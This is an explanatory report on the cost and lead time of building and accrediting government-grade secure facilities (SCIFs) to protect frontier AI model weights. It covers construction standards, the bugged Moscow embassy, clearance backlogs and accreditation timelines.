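# Cost and lead time of building and accrediting secure facilities for frontier AI compute

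## What a secure facility is, and how an AI data center differs from one

A secure facility is a room or building that a government has approved for work with secrets. The best-documented kind is the American sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, where officials and contractors handle intelligence secrets. Some proposals for protecting frontier AI models (the most capable models of their time) from foreign intelligence services would put the computers and some of the researchers in buildings made to similar standards. A spy would most want to copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Whether the proposals are practical depends largely on the security premium and the lead time. The security premium is how much more a secure facility costs than an otherwise identical ordinary one. The lead time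 is the time from the decision to build until protected work can start inside.

### The parts of a SCIF

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that the government splits into compartments, usually because disclosing it would reveal a source or collection method. The governing rule is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), which practitioners cite as Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). Agencies may process, store, use or discuss SCI only inside an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) gives the construction details.

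A secure facility starts with a continuous perimeter, which includes the walls, floor, ceiling, doors, windows and every opening for a duct, pipe or cable conduit. The floor and ceiling must resist break-ins and eavesdropping as well as the walls do. The standard wall is fairly ordinary, with three layers of wallboard on studs, sound-absorbing fill between them, and sealant at the top and bottom. Builders finish and paint it from the true floor to the true ceiling, so there is no gap above a suspended ceiling for someone to climb through. One stronger version adds plywood, and another adds steel mesh welded or screwed to the studs every six inches.

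The wall a SCIF needs depends partly on whether its occupants lock all the secret material in approved safes when they leave (closed storage) or leave it out (open storage). A running server can't go in a safe, so a data hall, the room in a data center that holds the racks of computers, would almost certainly count as open storage. For open storage, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires the mesh or plywood wall and a guard response within five minutes of an alarm, unless the site has "security in depth", meaning outer layers that make early detection of an intruder more likely. A fenced compound with controlled gates can qualify, in which case the standard wall is enough and the guards have 15 minutes. Many AI campuses have fences and gates anyway, so this concession could matter a good deal to them.

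Secure facilities need sound protection to keep people outside from overhearing secret discussions. A closed storage area with no discussion space therefore has no acoustic requirement, and the doors of a non-discussion area need no sound rating. A data hall is poorly suited to meetings, so an accrediting official (the person in an agency who approves a facility's design and grants or withdraws its accreditation) might well agree to treat it as a non-discussion area.

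A SCIF has one main entrance, with a government-approved deadbolt and combination lock. Emergency exits open only from the inside and are alarmed 24 hours a day. Designers are supposed to avoid windows, and any window less than 18 feet above the ground needs an alarm and protection against forced entry. Every perimeter door connects to an intrusion detection system, and guards respond to its alarms.

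In a secure facility, any vent or duct opening larger than 96 square inches, about the size of a sheet of letter paper, needs fixed steel bars or a grille unless it measures under six inches in one direction. Builders must also leave an access port so an inspector can check that the bars are still there. Electrical lines should enter at a single point. Metal pipes may need grounding or a non-conducting section where they cross the wall.

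The rule about pipes comes from TEMPEST, the US name for studying and protecting against unintentional signals from electronic equipment. Circuits radiate faintly as they switch, and some of the signal also escapes along power cables, data lines and pipes. An eavesdropper with a good receiver can sometimes recover what the machine was processing. The defenses are distance, filters on the cables, and shielding, in the form of conductive enclosures around a rack, a room or a building. Not every SCIF has shielding. A government-certified specialist reviews the plans for each one. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires radio-frequency protection, at that specialist's direction, where a SCIF processes information electronically and the signals would still be too strong at the edge of the "inspectable space", roughly the surrounding zone in which the occupants could find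 and remove a listening device. In a small office, foil-backed wallboard can be enough. A site with wide, well-guarded grounds may in principle need less shielding than a rented floor in a city tower.

An accrediting official may accept a non-standard solution that protects at least as well as the standard one. The head of an intelligence agency, or a senior official delegated that power, may also waive requirements for a documented mission need. This flexibility makes SCIF costs hard to predict from the published standards alone, since two officials can decide differently about similar buildings.

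### Building, computers and people

An operator who wants to do classified computing needs three approvals, and people outside government often run them together.

Accreditation is the formal decision that a particular facility may hold classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence gives the head of each intelligence agency the power to accredit SCIFs, and the agency head may delegate that power to one named official.

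System authorization is the separate approval of the computers and networks inside a facility. It falls under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 503*, a directive on managing the risks of information systems. That directive also uses the word "accreditation" for computers, which causes some of the confusion.

A cleared worker is someone the government has investigated and approved for access to classified information or sites. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Intelligence Community Directive 704* (2008) governs who is eligible for access to SCI. Under the directive's glossary, an eligible person must also go through a formal indoctrination and sign a non-disclosure agreement to get access.

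A company could therefore own an accredited building and still be unable to run a classified job in it, because nobody has authorized the new servers or because the technicians are waiting for clearances. Any of these approvals can determine the lead time. The distinction also matters for hardware refresh, which means replacing installed chips, racks or networks with newer ones, because swapping a rack changes the computers but not the building.

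### A SCIF and Security Level 5

Proposals to secure AI models usually use a different scale to set their targets. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer should be able to stop. Level 1 covers amateurs, Level 2 covers professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, and Level 3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 is meant to stop the routine operations of leading state hacking organizations, and Security Level 5 (SL5) the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

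*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes that last attacker as comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force, and it uses part of ICD 705 for its building requirements.

SL5 is a goal that an AI developer may set itself, whereas a SCIF is a legal category of facility that a government official must accredit. A company that followed every physical specification would have a very secure building, but it would not be a SCIF without accreditation. Under the draft standard, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does the accrediting official's job. This would presumably shorten the wait, but it would not give the company the right to handle government secrets. Accreditation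 alone does not achieve SL5, because RAND's levels also cover software, networks and insiders.

### A frontier AI data center in late 2026

People in the industry measure AI data centers by electrical power more than by floor space. "IT power" is the capacity available to the computing equipment; cooling and other overhead add 20 to 50%. The research group Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements. It tracks 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, is second, followed by the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns.

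| Site | IT power, late 2026 | Planned IT power | From land clearing to first operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW (2027) | about 8 months, beside an existing building |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW (2028) | about 16 months |
| Abilene | 824 MW | 824 MW | about 16 months |

The planned sizes come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), where the largest project is a Microsoft campus in Wisconsin with 2,263 megawatts due in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. The last column matters most for lead time because, if an ordinary building goes from bare ground to working chips in 16 months or less, even a few months of security review are a large share of the schedule.

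Abilene is the easiest site to describe in detail because its eight buildings are nearly identical. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts each building at about 103 megawatts of IT power and a capital cost of $3.9 billion, including chips. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, the first building was running in September 2025, and the last two probably came into use around the start of November 2026. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists Building 3 as a single-storey structure of 484,960 square feet, built of structural steel, insulated metal panels and glazing, with a scheduled construction time of one year and an estimated cost of $292 million, about 7% of the $3.9 billion. The registered figure may leave out much of the power and cooling equipment, but it suggests that doubling the cost of the shell alone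 would raise the building's total cost by well under a tenth.

Racks account for most of an AI data center's cost and power use. A rack is a cabinet a little over two meters tall. One common type, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 AI chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Racks in data centers that do other work commonly draw about 10 kilowatts. Fans can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows to chillers or cooling towers outdoors. At its New Carlisle data center, Amazon cools directly with air instead of using an outdoor cooling plant, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

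Power density is still rising. Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, draws about twice as much power as its predecessor and is the company's first to rely wholly on liquid cooling, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge*. In *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the server maker Supermicro sizes its cooling at 227 kilowatts per rack.

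New generations of AI chips arrive faster than new buildings. Oracle began delivering GB200 racks to Abilene in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that the first 110,000 processors at that site, running by October 2025, were GB200s, and that the next 110,000, in service by April 2026, were GB300s, the successor. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* reports that Vera Rubin shipments were starting by August 2026, the third generation in roughly 14 months. Much of the new hardware has gone into new halls, and it is less clear how long owners keep a chip before replacing it. Nvidia advertises its newest racks as fitting into existing liquid-cooled data centers, which would allow replacement in place. A secure site whose approval took as long as its construction could open with chips one or two generations old.

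AI data centers also differ from secure facilities in who builds them. Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and its developer, Crusoe, later said that 7,000 electricians and other tradespeople were coming every day, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*. Epoch AI points out that these workers come from many different organizations, which makes vetting them all hard. For a SCIF inside the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers American companies employing US citizens. It also allows permanent residents and certain other protected persons, with extra precautions that the accrediting official must ensure are carried out.

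### Office rules at campus scale

The SCIF specifications mostly describe office space, such as open bays with cubicles, private offices and conference rooms. Separate rules cover aircraft, ships and temporary shelters. The intelligence community keeps an inventory of its SCIFs but does not publish it, so outsiders don't know the typical size. A common assumption is a few thousand square feet, which is plausible for an office suite. Some classified data centers are far larger, but they are a small minority of accredited facilities.

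One Abilene building is 97 times as large as the assumed 5,000-square-foot office, and the eight together, at about 3.9 million square feet, are nearly 800 times as large. Wall area grows more slowly than floor and ceiling area. If we assume that one building is square and has 30-foot walls, it has about 84,000 square feet of outside wall and 970,000 square feet of floor and ceiling. In an office tower, the concrete slabs above and below a SCIF already provide much of the protection needed there. In a single-storey data center, the ceiling is a light roof of nearly half a million square feet, and an accrediting official would have to find it as secure as the walls.

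The next difficulty is cooling, which requires far larger openings with air than with water. If water carries off all of one Abilene building's 103 megawatts, warming by 10°C and moving at three meters per second, the pipes need a combined cross-section of only about nine square feet in each direction. At New Carlisle, each of the first buildings has about 57 megawatts. If outside air does all the cooling there, warming by 12°C and entering at 2.5 meters per second, the intakes need about 17,000 square feet of opening, and the exhausts need about as much again. The temperatures and speeds are assumptions, but no reasonable values would close the gap. Under rules that require bars on an opening the size of a sheet of paper, liquid cooling is much easier to secure than air cooling.

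Other requirements for secure facilities also suit AI data centers poorly. A single entry point for electricity makes sense for an office but is awkward for a building that draws as much power as a small city and needs redundant feeds. A building of nearly half a million square feet also needs many emergency exits, each with its own lock and alarm.

The racks, however, take up very little room. Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene building holds about 50,000 AI chips, or some 700 racks at 72 chips each. Each rack stands on about half a square meter, so together they cover roughly 3,700 square feet, which is less than 1% of the floor and about the size of the assumed office. Aisles, network equipment, storage, pumps and electrical gear account for much of the rest. A designer can draw the secure perimeter around the racks, the data hall, the building or the whole campus, and the amount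 of wall, roof and shielding to pay for depends heavily on that choice.

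## The bugged US embassy in Moscow, and who may build a secure facility today

The price and lead time of a secure facility also depend on who builds it. Walls, locks and alarms keep intruders out of a finished building, but they don't protect against a device that a worker sealed into the concrete during construction. The US embassy in Moscow is a well-documented example.

### How the devices got in

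In 1969 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange sites for new embassies in each other's capitals. A second agreement, in December 1972, let the Soviets supply the materials and build the foundation and structure of the American office building, according to U.S. Embassy Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Soviet workers would also install most of the other systems under American supervision. Only the interior finishing of the top four of the eight floors would be entirely American work. The embassy laid the cornerstone in September 1979.

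Soviet factories cast the embassy's concrete components off site without American supervision, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) reports that workers turned lengths of reinforcing steel into transmitters and put devices where steel beams met. They also threw loose diodes, wrenches and pipes into the concrete so that scanners and metal detectors would find something almost everywhere.

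The Soviet Union, which was building its own embassy in Washington at the time, accepted only concrete poured on site, inspected all materials, and stopped work when it had questions. About 30 Soviet personnel watched an average of 100 American workers. In Moscow, 20 to 30 US Navy construction sailors watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers, and "mishaps" soon disabled the Americans' perimeter sensors and cameras. US intelligence agencies had assumed at the outset that they could neutralize any devices they found.

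That assumption was wrong. The Americans suspended work on August 17, 1985, with the building 65% complete and about $23 million of its $65 million budget spent. Inspectors then found devices throughout the structure. In *Embassy Moscow*, Henry Hyde (1990), then the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, told Congress that digging them out was slow and expensive, and that engineers had begun to worry that the search was weakening the building. In December 1991 the head of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, gave the US ambassador the plans of the bugging system, but they didn't help much because nobody could be sure they were complete.

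### What the rebuilding cost

By 1990 the government had estimates for several options. Replacing the top three floors would cost $202 million, replacing the top five $225 million, and tearing down and rebuilding everything $270 million. Finishing the building for unclassified work and adding a secure annex might cost $320 to $350 million. Hyde warned that these projections were unreliable. If they were roughly right, keeping five of the eight floors would have saved only about a quarter of the cost of rebuilding everything.

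Congress eventually appropriated $240 million for a partial rebuild. Contractors took the building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four new floors and a penthouse. The new floors housed the sensitive work, and the lower floors housed public and low-security functions. The builders and their workers held Top Secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted materials and furniture from Finland into Russia.

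The dates show where the time went:

| Stage | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Study, dispute and negotiation | August 1985 to October 1994 | about 9 years 2 months |
| Design and hiring a builder | October 1994 to May 1996 | about 1 year 7 months |
| Demolition, construction and approval | May 1996 to May 2000 | 4 years |

The secure building therefore took about five and a half years from congressional approval to occupancy, close to the State Department's prediction for a complete rebuild. Most of the 15-year delay came from deciding what to do with the bugged building.

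While the work was under way, Deseret News' *Is U.S. Chancery Rising Again in Moscow* put the total cost at $376 million, including money spent before the stoppage. It also reported that the British were building a 215,000-square-foot embassy nearby for about $98 million, or about $460 per square foot. The $240 million rebuild of the 175,000-square-foot American building came to about $1,370 per square foot, three times as much.

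That ratio can't be read as a security premium. The British used at least some Russian labor, didn't import their materials from 5,000 miles away, and wouldn't discuss their precautions against bugging. An American spokesman also pointed to the cost of destroying the old building, but Hyde had put demolition at only $10 million, which can't explain much of the gap. Imported labor and materials probably explain a good deal more, and an American AI campus would avoid most of that expense.

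### Construction security today

Each American SCIF project now needs a construction security plan, which sets out how the builders will prevent anyone from using workers, materials or the site itself to plant devices. A site security manager writes the plan, and the accrediting official must approve it before anyone awards the construction contract. The manager then controls access to the site, inspects it periodically, and reports violations to the accrediting official within three business days. On a large project, the accrediting official can make the manager's job full-time.

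Three other groups may work under the plan. Construction surveillance technicians, who know both surveillance and the building trades, watch uncleared workers for signs that someone is planting a device. Cleared American guards screen people, vehicles and equipment at the gates. Escorts accompany uncleared workers where the plan doesn't let them go alone.

The rules depend heavily on the site. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sorts foreign locations by technical threat, roughly the local risk of bugging and similar attacks. For SCIFs outside embassy compounds, the main differences are these:

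| | Inside the United States | Abroad, low or medium threat | Abroad, high or critical threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies; citizens preferred, permanent residents possible | US citizens and US firms | US citizens and US firms |
| Finish work, such as closing walls, taping wallboard and painting | No general clearance rule | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
| Surveillance technicians | If the accrediting official requires them | From the start of the SCIF or its major utilities | Also during work on adjacent areas |
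| Guards at the site | Not automatic | Mandatory | Mandatory, with cleared Americans protecting the site |
| Share of materials picked at random from general stock | No set limit | Up to 35% | Up to 25% |

There are exceptions. On a foreign military base, for example, the accrediting official may allow foreign workers to do general construction, and a project that uses only Top Secret-cleared contractors doesn't need surveillance technicians.

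The materials rules for foreign sites address the precast concrete problem. Builders may buy an item fairly freely if the site has an approved way to inspect it. They then inspect it and lock it in a secure storage area until they need it. Other items normally come from the United States, either with a courier who keeps them in sight or in a container that would show tampering. If the courier loses sight of the shipment, nobody may use it in the SCIF.

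Sometimes a cleared American may instead buy such items locally, choosing at random from the shelves of several suppliers without saying what the items are for. An intelligence service would then have to tamper with much of the local stock to have a good chance of getting one device into the building. Buyers are also supposed to avoid returning to the same shop, because the service could target a shop they used regularly.

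### Which American trades need clearances

For a new SCIF inside the United States, the general construction rules don't require clearances for the people who pour concrete, erect steel, run pipes and cables, hang wallboard or paint. The preference for US citizens still applies to them. The accrediting official may also require surveillance technicians, and the construction security plan can add searches, identity checks or escorts.

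A separate chapter of the specifications covers the installation and testing of alarms, so a builder shouldn't assume that the general rule applies to alarm installers. In a renovation, barriers must separate the builders from the people doing secret work. Once a SCIF is operating, technicians who service equipment inside it will normally need either a clearance and the right access, or an escort. This requirement matters more for an AI data center than for an office, because people will be replacing racks and fixing coolant leaks for as long as the building is in use.

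An agency can also write stricter terms into its contract. It might require a cleared construction company if the drawings are classified, or cleared electricians in particular rooms. The published rules are a minimum, and a facility meant to stop the most capable intelligence services could reasonably go beyond them.

### How long a clearance takes

If a project does want cleared workers, the wait for clearances is a serious problem. In early 2025, agencies across the government took an average of 206 days to complete the fastest 90% of initial Top Secret clearances, against a goal of 114 days, according to *Personnel Vetting*, which Czyz (2026) presented to Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The average had been rising since fiscal 2022.

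Workers at private companies have waited even longer. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reported waits of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, again for the fastest 90%. The waits had risen to 243 and 197 days in later ClearanceJobs figures. The 243 days included 20 to start the case, 97 to investigate the applicant, and 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance (adjudication).

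Adjudication has become the slowest step, so faster investigations will help construction companies only if the adjudicators catch up. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which does about 95% of the government's background investigations and also inspects contractors' secure facilities, now investigates much faster than it did. The *FY26 Q2 Personnel Vetting QPR*, a quarterly progress report, gives averages of 57 days for Top Secret and 44 for Secret, the fastest in more than a decade. These averages cover the agency's investigations for the whole government, which may be why they are lower than the 97 days for private companies. The backlog of investigations also fell by 56% during 2025, to about 117,000 cases, according to the *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, though it started to grow again in 2026.

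All these numbers warrant some caution. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) checked 305 statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 63% of them inaccurate or incomplete. Of the 42 statistics on timeliness, 36 were inaccurate.

Most of the timeliness errors came from one mistake in how the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency calculated averages for the fastest 90% of clearances. It should have dropped the tenth of cases with the longest total times and used the same remaining cases for every phase, but it also dropped the slowest tenth within each phase. The agency therefore left out of the adjudication average any case that was fairly quick overall but slow in adjudication, which made adjudication look faster than it was. For one agency whose clearances it measured, the mistake lowered the average time to start a case from 36 days to 28.

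The agency made this mistake from fiscal 2020 and corrected it starting with the first quarter of fiscal 2025, so the more recent waits should be free of it. The mistake still weakens comparisons with earlier years, and some of the apparent slowdown could come from better counting. The 90% averages also exclude the slowest tenth of applicants, who could include an electrician the project can't replace. GAO also found that the official wait times had left out up to 15 days that applicants spent filling in and correcting their forms.

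A builder shouldn't plan around the new computer system that is meant to speed up the process. The Defense Department began developing the system, called National Background Investigation Services, in 2016 and expected to finish in 2019. It now aims to finish by the end of fiscal 2027. By the end of fiscal 2024, the department had spent $2.4 billion on the new system and the old ones it was meant to replace, and it expects to spend another $2.2 billion through fiscal 2031. Czyz judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule, partly because the program hadn't analyzed which risks were most likely to delay it.

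AI may help sooner. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who describes using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go to a human. Some steps may take only hours, but the total waits reported so far are far longer.

### Cleared labor and an AI campus

A wait of 243 days, or eight months, is about half the time Abilene took to go from land clearing to first operation, and about as long as Colossus 2 took. If a company applied for its workers' clearances when it began clearing land, most of the clearances would arrive too late for the foundations and steel, though probably in time for some of the interior work. To have cleared workers from the start, it would need to hire people who already hold clearances or apply long before construction.

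The number of applications is a smaller problem. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency conducts around 2 million background investigations a year, many of them simpler than a Top Secret case. Another 3,000 applicants from one campus would add less than 3% to the backlog of 117,000, though they would still have to wait for their clearances.

There seems to be no public count of construction firms or tradespeople with SCIF experience. The new vetting system is meant to serve over 13,000 industry organizations, but these include all kinds of contractors, most of which presumably don't build anything. Three American firms formed a joint venture for the Moscow project, with about 300 cleared construction workers on site. Abilene had ten times as many workers in July 2025, and its developer later spoke of 7,000 a day. A company that wanted to staff a campus of that size entirely with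 cleared tradespeople would therefore need 10 to 23 times as many as worked in Moscow, and it would have to compete for them with the government's own projects.

The alternative is to let uncleared workers build and have cleared people watch them. There is no fixed ratio of watchers to workers, even for foreign sites, where the site security manager sets the number of escorts case by case. The table uses a high and a low ratio from the two embassy projects, and an assumed middle ratio. It applies them to a site of 3,000 workers, and to a case where only 300 of those workers (also an assumption) are in areas that need watching.

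| Ratio | Watchers for 3,000 workers | Watchers for 300 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet practice in Washington, 30 per 100 | 900 | 90 |
| One watcher per 10 workers | 300 | 30 |
| American practice in Moscow, 20–30 per 600–800 | 75–150 | 8–15 |

The ratio in the lowest row failed, so a serious project would presumably want to be well above it. But the Soviet ratio suited an embassy in a rival's capital, where the host country's intelligence service could easily place people among the workers. That risk is smaller at an American site, and a company might get by with fewer watchers if it checked its workers and materials well. Watchers at any of these ratios would add to the wage bill, and the Army Corps of Engineers has its own cost factors for construction surveillance.

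People who believe labor is the binding limit can point to the first column, because finding 900 people who understand both surveillance and construction, and who have or can get a Top Secret clearance, could easily take longer than putting up the building. The usual reply is that only some zones and phases need that protection. On a large campus, many workers build roads, car parks, substations, offices and cooling plant outside any sensible secure perimeter, and nobody has to watch them. The Moscow rebuild worked on a similar principle, since the Americans kept floors they didn't trust and moved the secret work above them.

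This reply is mostly right, but Moscow also shows its weak point. The bugs were built into the structure early, partly in factories that no American was watching. AI data centers also use many factory-made parts, such as electrical modules and pump units, so a company could guard its site perfectly and still install a compromised component. Equipment inside the embassy was bugged too. In 1984, American officials found transmitters in its typewriters. For a data hall, the racks, network gear and power equipment are probably a bigger concern than the concrete, because they handle the model weights directly or carry signals from the machines that do.

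The choice of perimeter therefore largely determines how much cleared labor a campus needs. If the perimeter follows the outside walls of each building, the company has to consider the security of the foundations, the steel and nearly everyone who works on them. If it surrounds only the data halls or the racks, ordinary workers can do most of the general construction, and cleared workers can concentrate on the walls of the secure zone, the cables and pipes that cross it, and the installation of the computers. A company that chose the smaller perimeter and started applying for clearances before buying land would probably still find cleared labor expensive and hard to schedule, but the site's opening date probably wouldn't depend on it.

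## How a contractor's secure facility gets accredited, and how long it takes

Government approval can delay a secure site longer than the search for cleared workers can, and the company has less control over it. Suppose a company plans to build a new data hall to run AI models on secret data for an intelligence agency. It needs approval for the project, the design, the finished building, the computers and the staff, roughly in that order, although some steps can overlap.

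### Why an AI company can't simply apply

Under the rules of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), only intelligence agencies can accredit a SCIF, and they don't take applications from the general public. A company therefore needs a sponsor, which is a government agency that has classified work for the company and a reason to have it done on the company's premises. Without a sponsor, nobody will review the company's plans, and the company has no classified material to put in the building.

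Accreditation is a problem for many proposals to protect AI models, because model weights are usually trade secrets, not government secrets. A developer that only wants to keep its weights away from foreign spies has no intelligence to store, so no agency has a reason to accredit its building. The developer could still build to the same specifications and approve the result itself, as the draft SL5 standard envisages. An agency that wanted to help could presumably create a reason for accreditation by giving the developer a classified contract.

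The company also needs a facility clearance, which is the government's finding that the company, rather than a building, is eligible for access to classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) grants most of these clearances, and some of the "cleared facilities" it oversees hold no classified material, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). New companies need a sponsor for this step too. DCSA is drafting a handbook to reduce the number of sponsorship packages it rejects, according to the March minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss the rules for classified work.

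The queue for facility clearances doesn't seem very long. DCSA had fewer than 300 cases pending in May 2025 and had issued 32% more clearances than a year earlier, according to NISPPAC's *Public Meeting Report for the 74th Meeting* (2025). The paperwork may take longer than the queue. Each company has to disclose its foreign ties on a form that, since 2025, has asked about any contract, agreement or understanding with a foreign person or company. In the March 2026 transcript from NISPPAC (2026), a contractors' representative complained that the form takes months of internal coordination. An AI developer with foreign investors and business customers worldwide would have a lot to list.

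### Approvals before construction

The first approval is concept approval, in which the sponsor and the accrediting official agree that the work needs a SCIF and that no existing one is suitable. Agencies don't seem to publish how long this takes.

The company then fills in ODNI's 20-page *SCIF Pre-Construction Checklist*, which gives the accrediting official enough information to set the minimum security requirements. It covers the size of the SCIF, the ownership of the construction firms, the clearances and citizenship of the workers, and the plans for guards and surveillance technicians. The company may mark an answer as unknown and explain why, so it can send the checklist before it has chosen a builder. The site security manager, surveillance technicians and cleared guards can't be under contract to the general contractor, since they would then be monitoring their own employer. The company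 must hire them separately, or the government must supply them.

If the SCIF will occupy only part of a building, the company must state on the checklist whether foreign nationals will work elsewhere in the building, and whether they could touch the SCIF's walls, floor or ceiling. ODNI counts everyone who isn't a US citizen as a foreign national here, including permanent residents. This could be awkward for AI developers, which employ many such people. A company could probably keep them away from the perimeter of a data hall with few staff, but would find this harder with a secure office for researchers in the middle of its headquarters.

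A separate TEMPEST checklist goes through the accrediting official to the government specialist who recommends countermeasures. It's best to settle the countermeasures before the detailed drawings, because adding shielding later can mean opening finished walls. The requirements depend partly on the sponsor. The Navy has required radio-frequency countermeasures in all its new SCIFs since January 2023, according to its construction command, NAVFAC (2024). The CIA told contractors in May 2025 that it would accredit a space built to CIA standards without requiring TEMPEST testing, and that they needn't pay for tests themselves.

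Reviewers also examine the construction security plan and the drawings, typically when the drawings are 30, 60 and 90 percent complete. The plan needs approval before the construction contract, so it is difficult to start building during the review. If the official agrees, the company could perhaps start on roads, substations and other work outside the secure perimeter under separate contracts.

An unusual building may also need a waiver, and an AI data hall with several large power feeds could well count as unusual. The accrediting official has to request the waiver in writing, listing every deviation, and someone else has to grant it. Intelligence agencies must make a SCIF without a waiver available to one another, but when a SCIF has a waiver, the accrediting official makes a separate recommendation about sharing it. A company that wants to serve several agencies from one site therefore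 has a good reason to stick to the standard design.

Even with a standard design, sharing may not go smoothly. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, found significant shortfalls in how agencies apply the principle. Contractors made the same complaint in March 2026, telling officials that their government customers interpret the rules differently.

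### From construction to the first classified job

Inspectors need to see the inside of the walls before the builders close them, because checking the mesh, sealant or foil afterward means taking down the wallboard. The site security manager can do much of this inspection and keep photographs, but a visit from the accrediting agency has to fit both the agency's schedule and the builder's.

When construction is finished, the company assembles the final file. The main document is a "fixed facility checklist", which describes the SCIF as built. The company usually attaches floor plans, alarm and sound test results, and operating and emergency procedures. The accrediting official reviews the file, has someone inspect the site, and either accredits the SCIF or sends the company a list of things to fix.

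System authorization follows the previous step or partly overlaps it. DCSA takes an average of 64 days to assess and authorize a contractor's classified system, against a limit of 90 days. It authorized 548 systems between the start of fiscal 2026 and mid-March. These are the best official figures for any step in the process, but they fit an AI data hall rather poorly. They cover DCSA's caseload, whereas computers in a SCIF would need approval under the intelligence agencies' separate directive. Most of the systems DCSA authorizes are probably also far smaller than an AI data hall. For some shared or networked systems, other defense offices must finish their approvals before DCSA can begin, so the total wait may be longer than 64 days.

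The company can prepare most of the authorization paperwork during construction, but nobody can test racks that haven't arrived.

Finally, the staff need access to SCI, which they can get before the building is finished. Contractors have complained since early 2025 about delays in nominating and indoctrinating their employees. These delays may get shorter. The Department of the Air Force cut its processing times by 60 to 80% in a pilot program, which a Pentagon official credited with recovering about $100 million a year in lost billable work.

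### A fast and a slow timeline

Public estimates of the whole process are rough and seem to conflict. A contractors' representative told NISPPAC in March 2026 that accreditation was taking 12 to 18 months. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a law firm's guide, gave the same range for accreditation itself and warned that it could get longer. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) puts planning, construction and accreditation together at 12 to 24 months or longer. If accreditation took 18 months after a building was finished, few projects could be done within 24 months.

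The most likely explanation is that the 12 to 18 months start when the company first submits its plans, and so include much of the construction. None of the three sources specifies the starting point or offers data. The contractors were also pressing for faster service, and Cushman & Wakefield is a property broker whose customers include the companies it was urging not to wait. The NISPPAC figure is less certain than it appears in the minutes, which give it as a flat statement, because the transcript shows that the representative began with "if it takes 12 to 18 months".

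In August 2025 the House Rules Committee (2025) received a draft amendment to the annual defense bill that would have required a report on the average accreditation time, the causes of delay, and every request pending for more than 30 days.

The table gives two possible timelines for a modest facility, such as an office suite or a single small data hall.

| Step | Fast | Slow | What can overlap with it |
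|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor, concept approval and checklist | 1 month | 6 months | Site search, early design, clearance applications |
| TEMPEST, design and security plan reviews | 3 months | 12 months | Work outside the secure perimeter |
| Construction | 6 months | 12 months | Staff access, system paperwork |
| Final inspection and accreditation | 2 months | 6 months | System authorization |
| System authorization | 2 months, during the previous step | 3 months, after accreditation | Final inspection |
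| **Total** | **12 months** | **39 months** | |

Only the last step uses official figures, which are DCSA's 64-day average and 90-day limit. The slow case treats the contractors' figure of 18 months as review time alone and adds construction time to it. The split of those 18 months into 12 before construction and six after is an assumption, as are all the other durations. The slow case is pessimistic because almost none of its steps overlap. The fast case assumes that the company already has a sponsor and a facility clearance and needs no waiver, and its total matches the low end of industry estimates.

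A large AI building would take longer to build. If construction took 16 months instead of the times above, as Abilene did from land clearing to first operation, the totals would be 22 months in the fast case and 43 in the slow one. The approvals would then add six or 27 months to the schedule of an ordinary data center. But ordinary projects also spend time finding land and power before clearing land, and a company that used this time for the early reviews might add as little as two months in the fast case.

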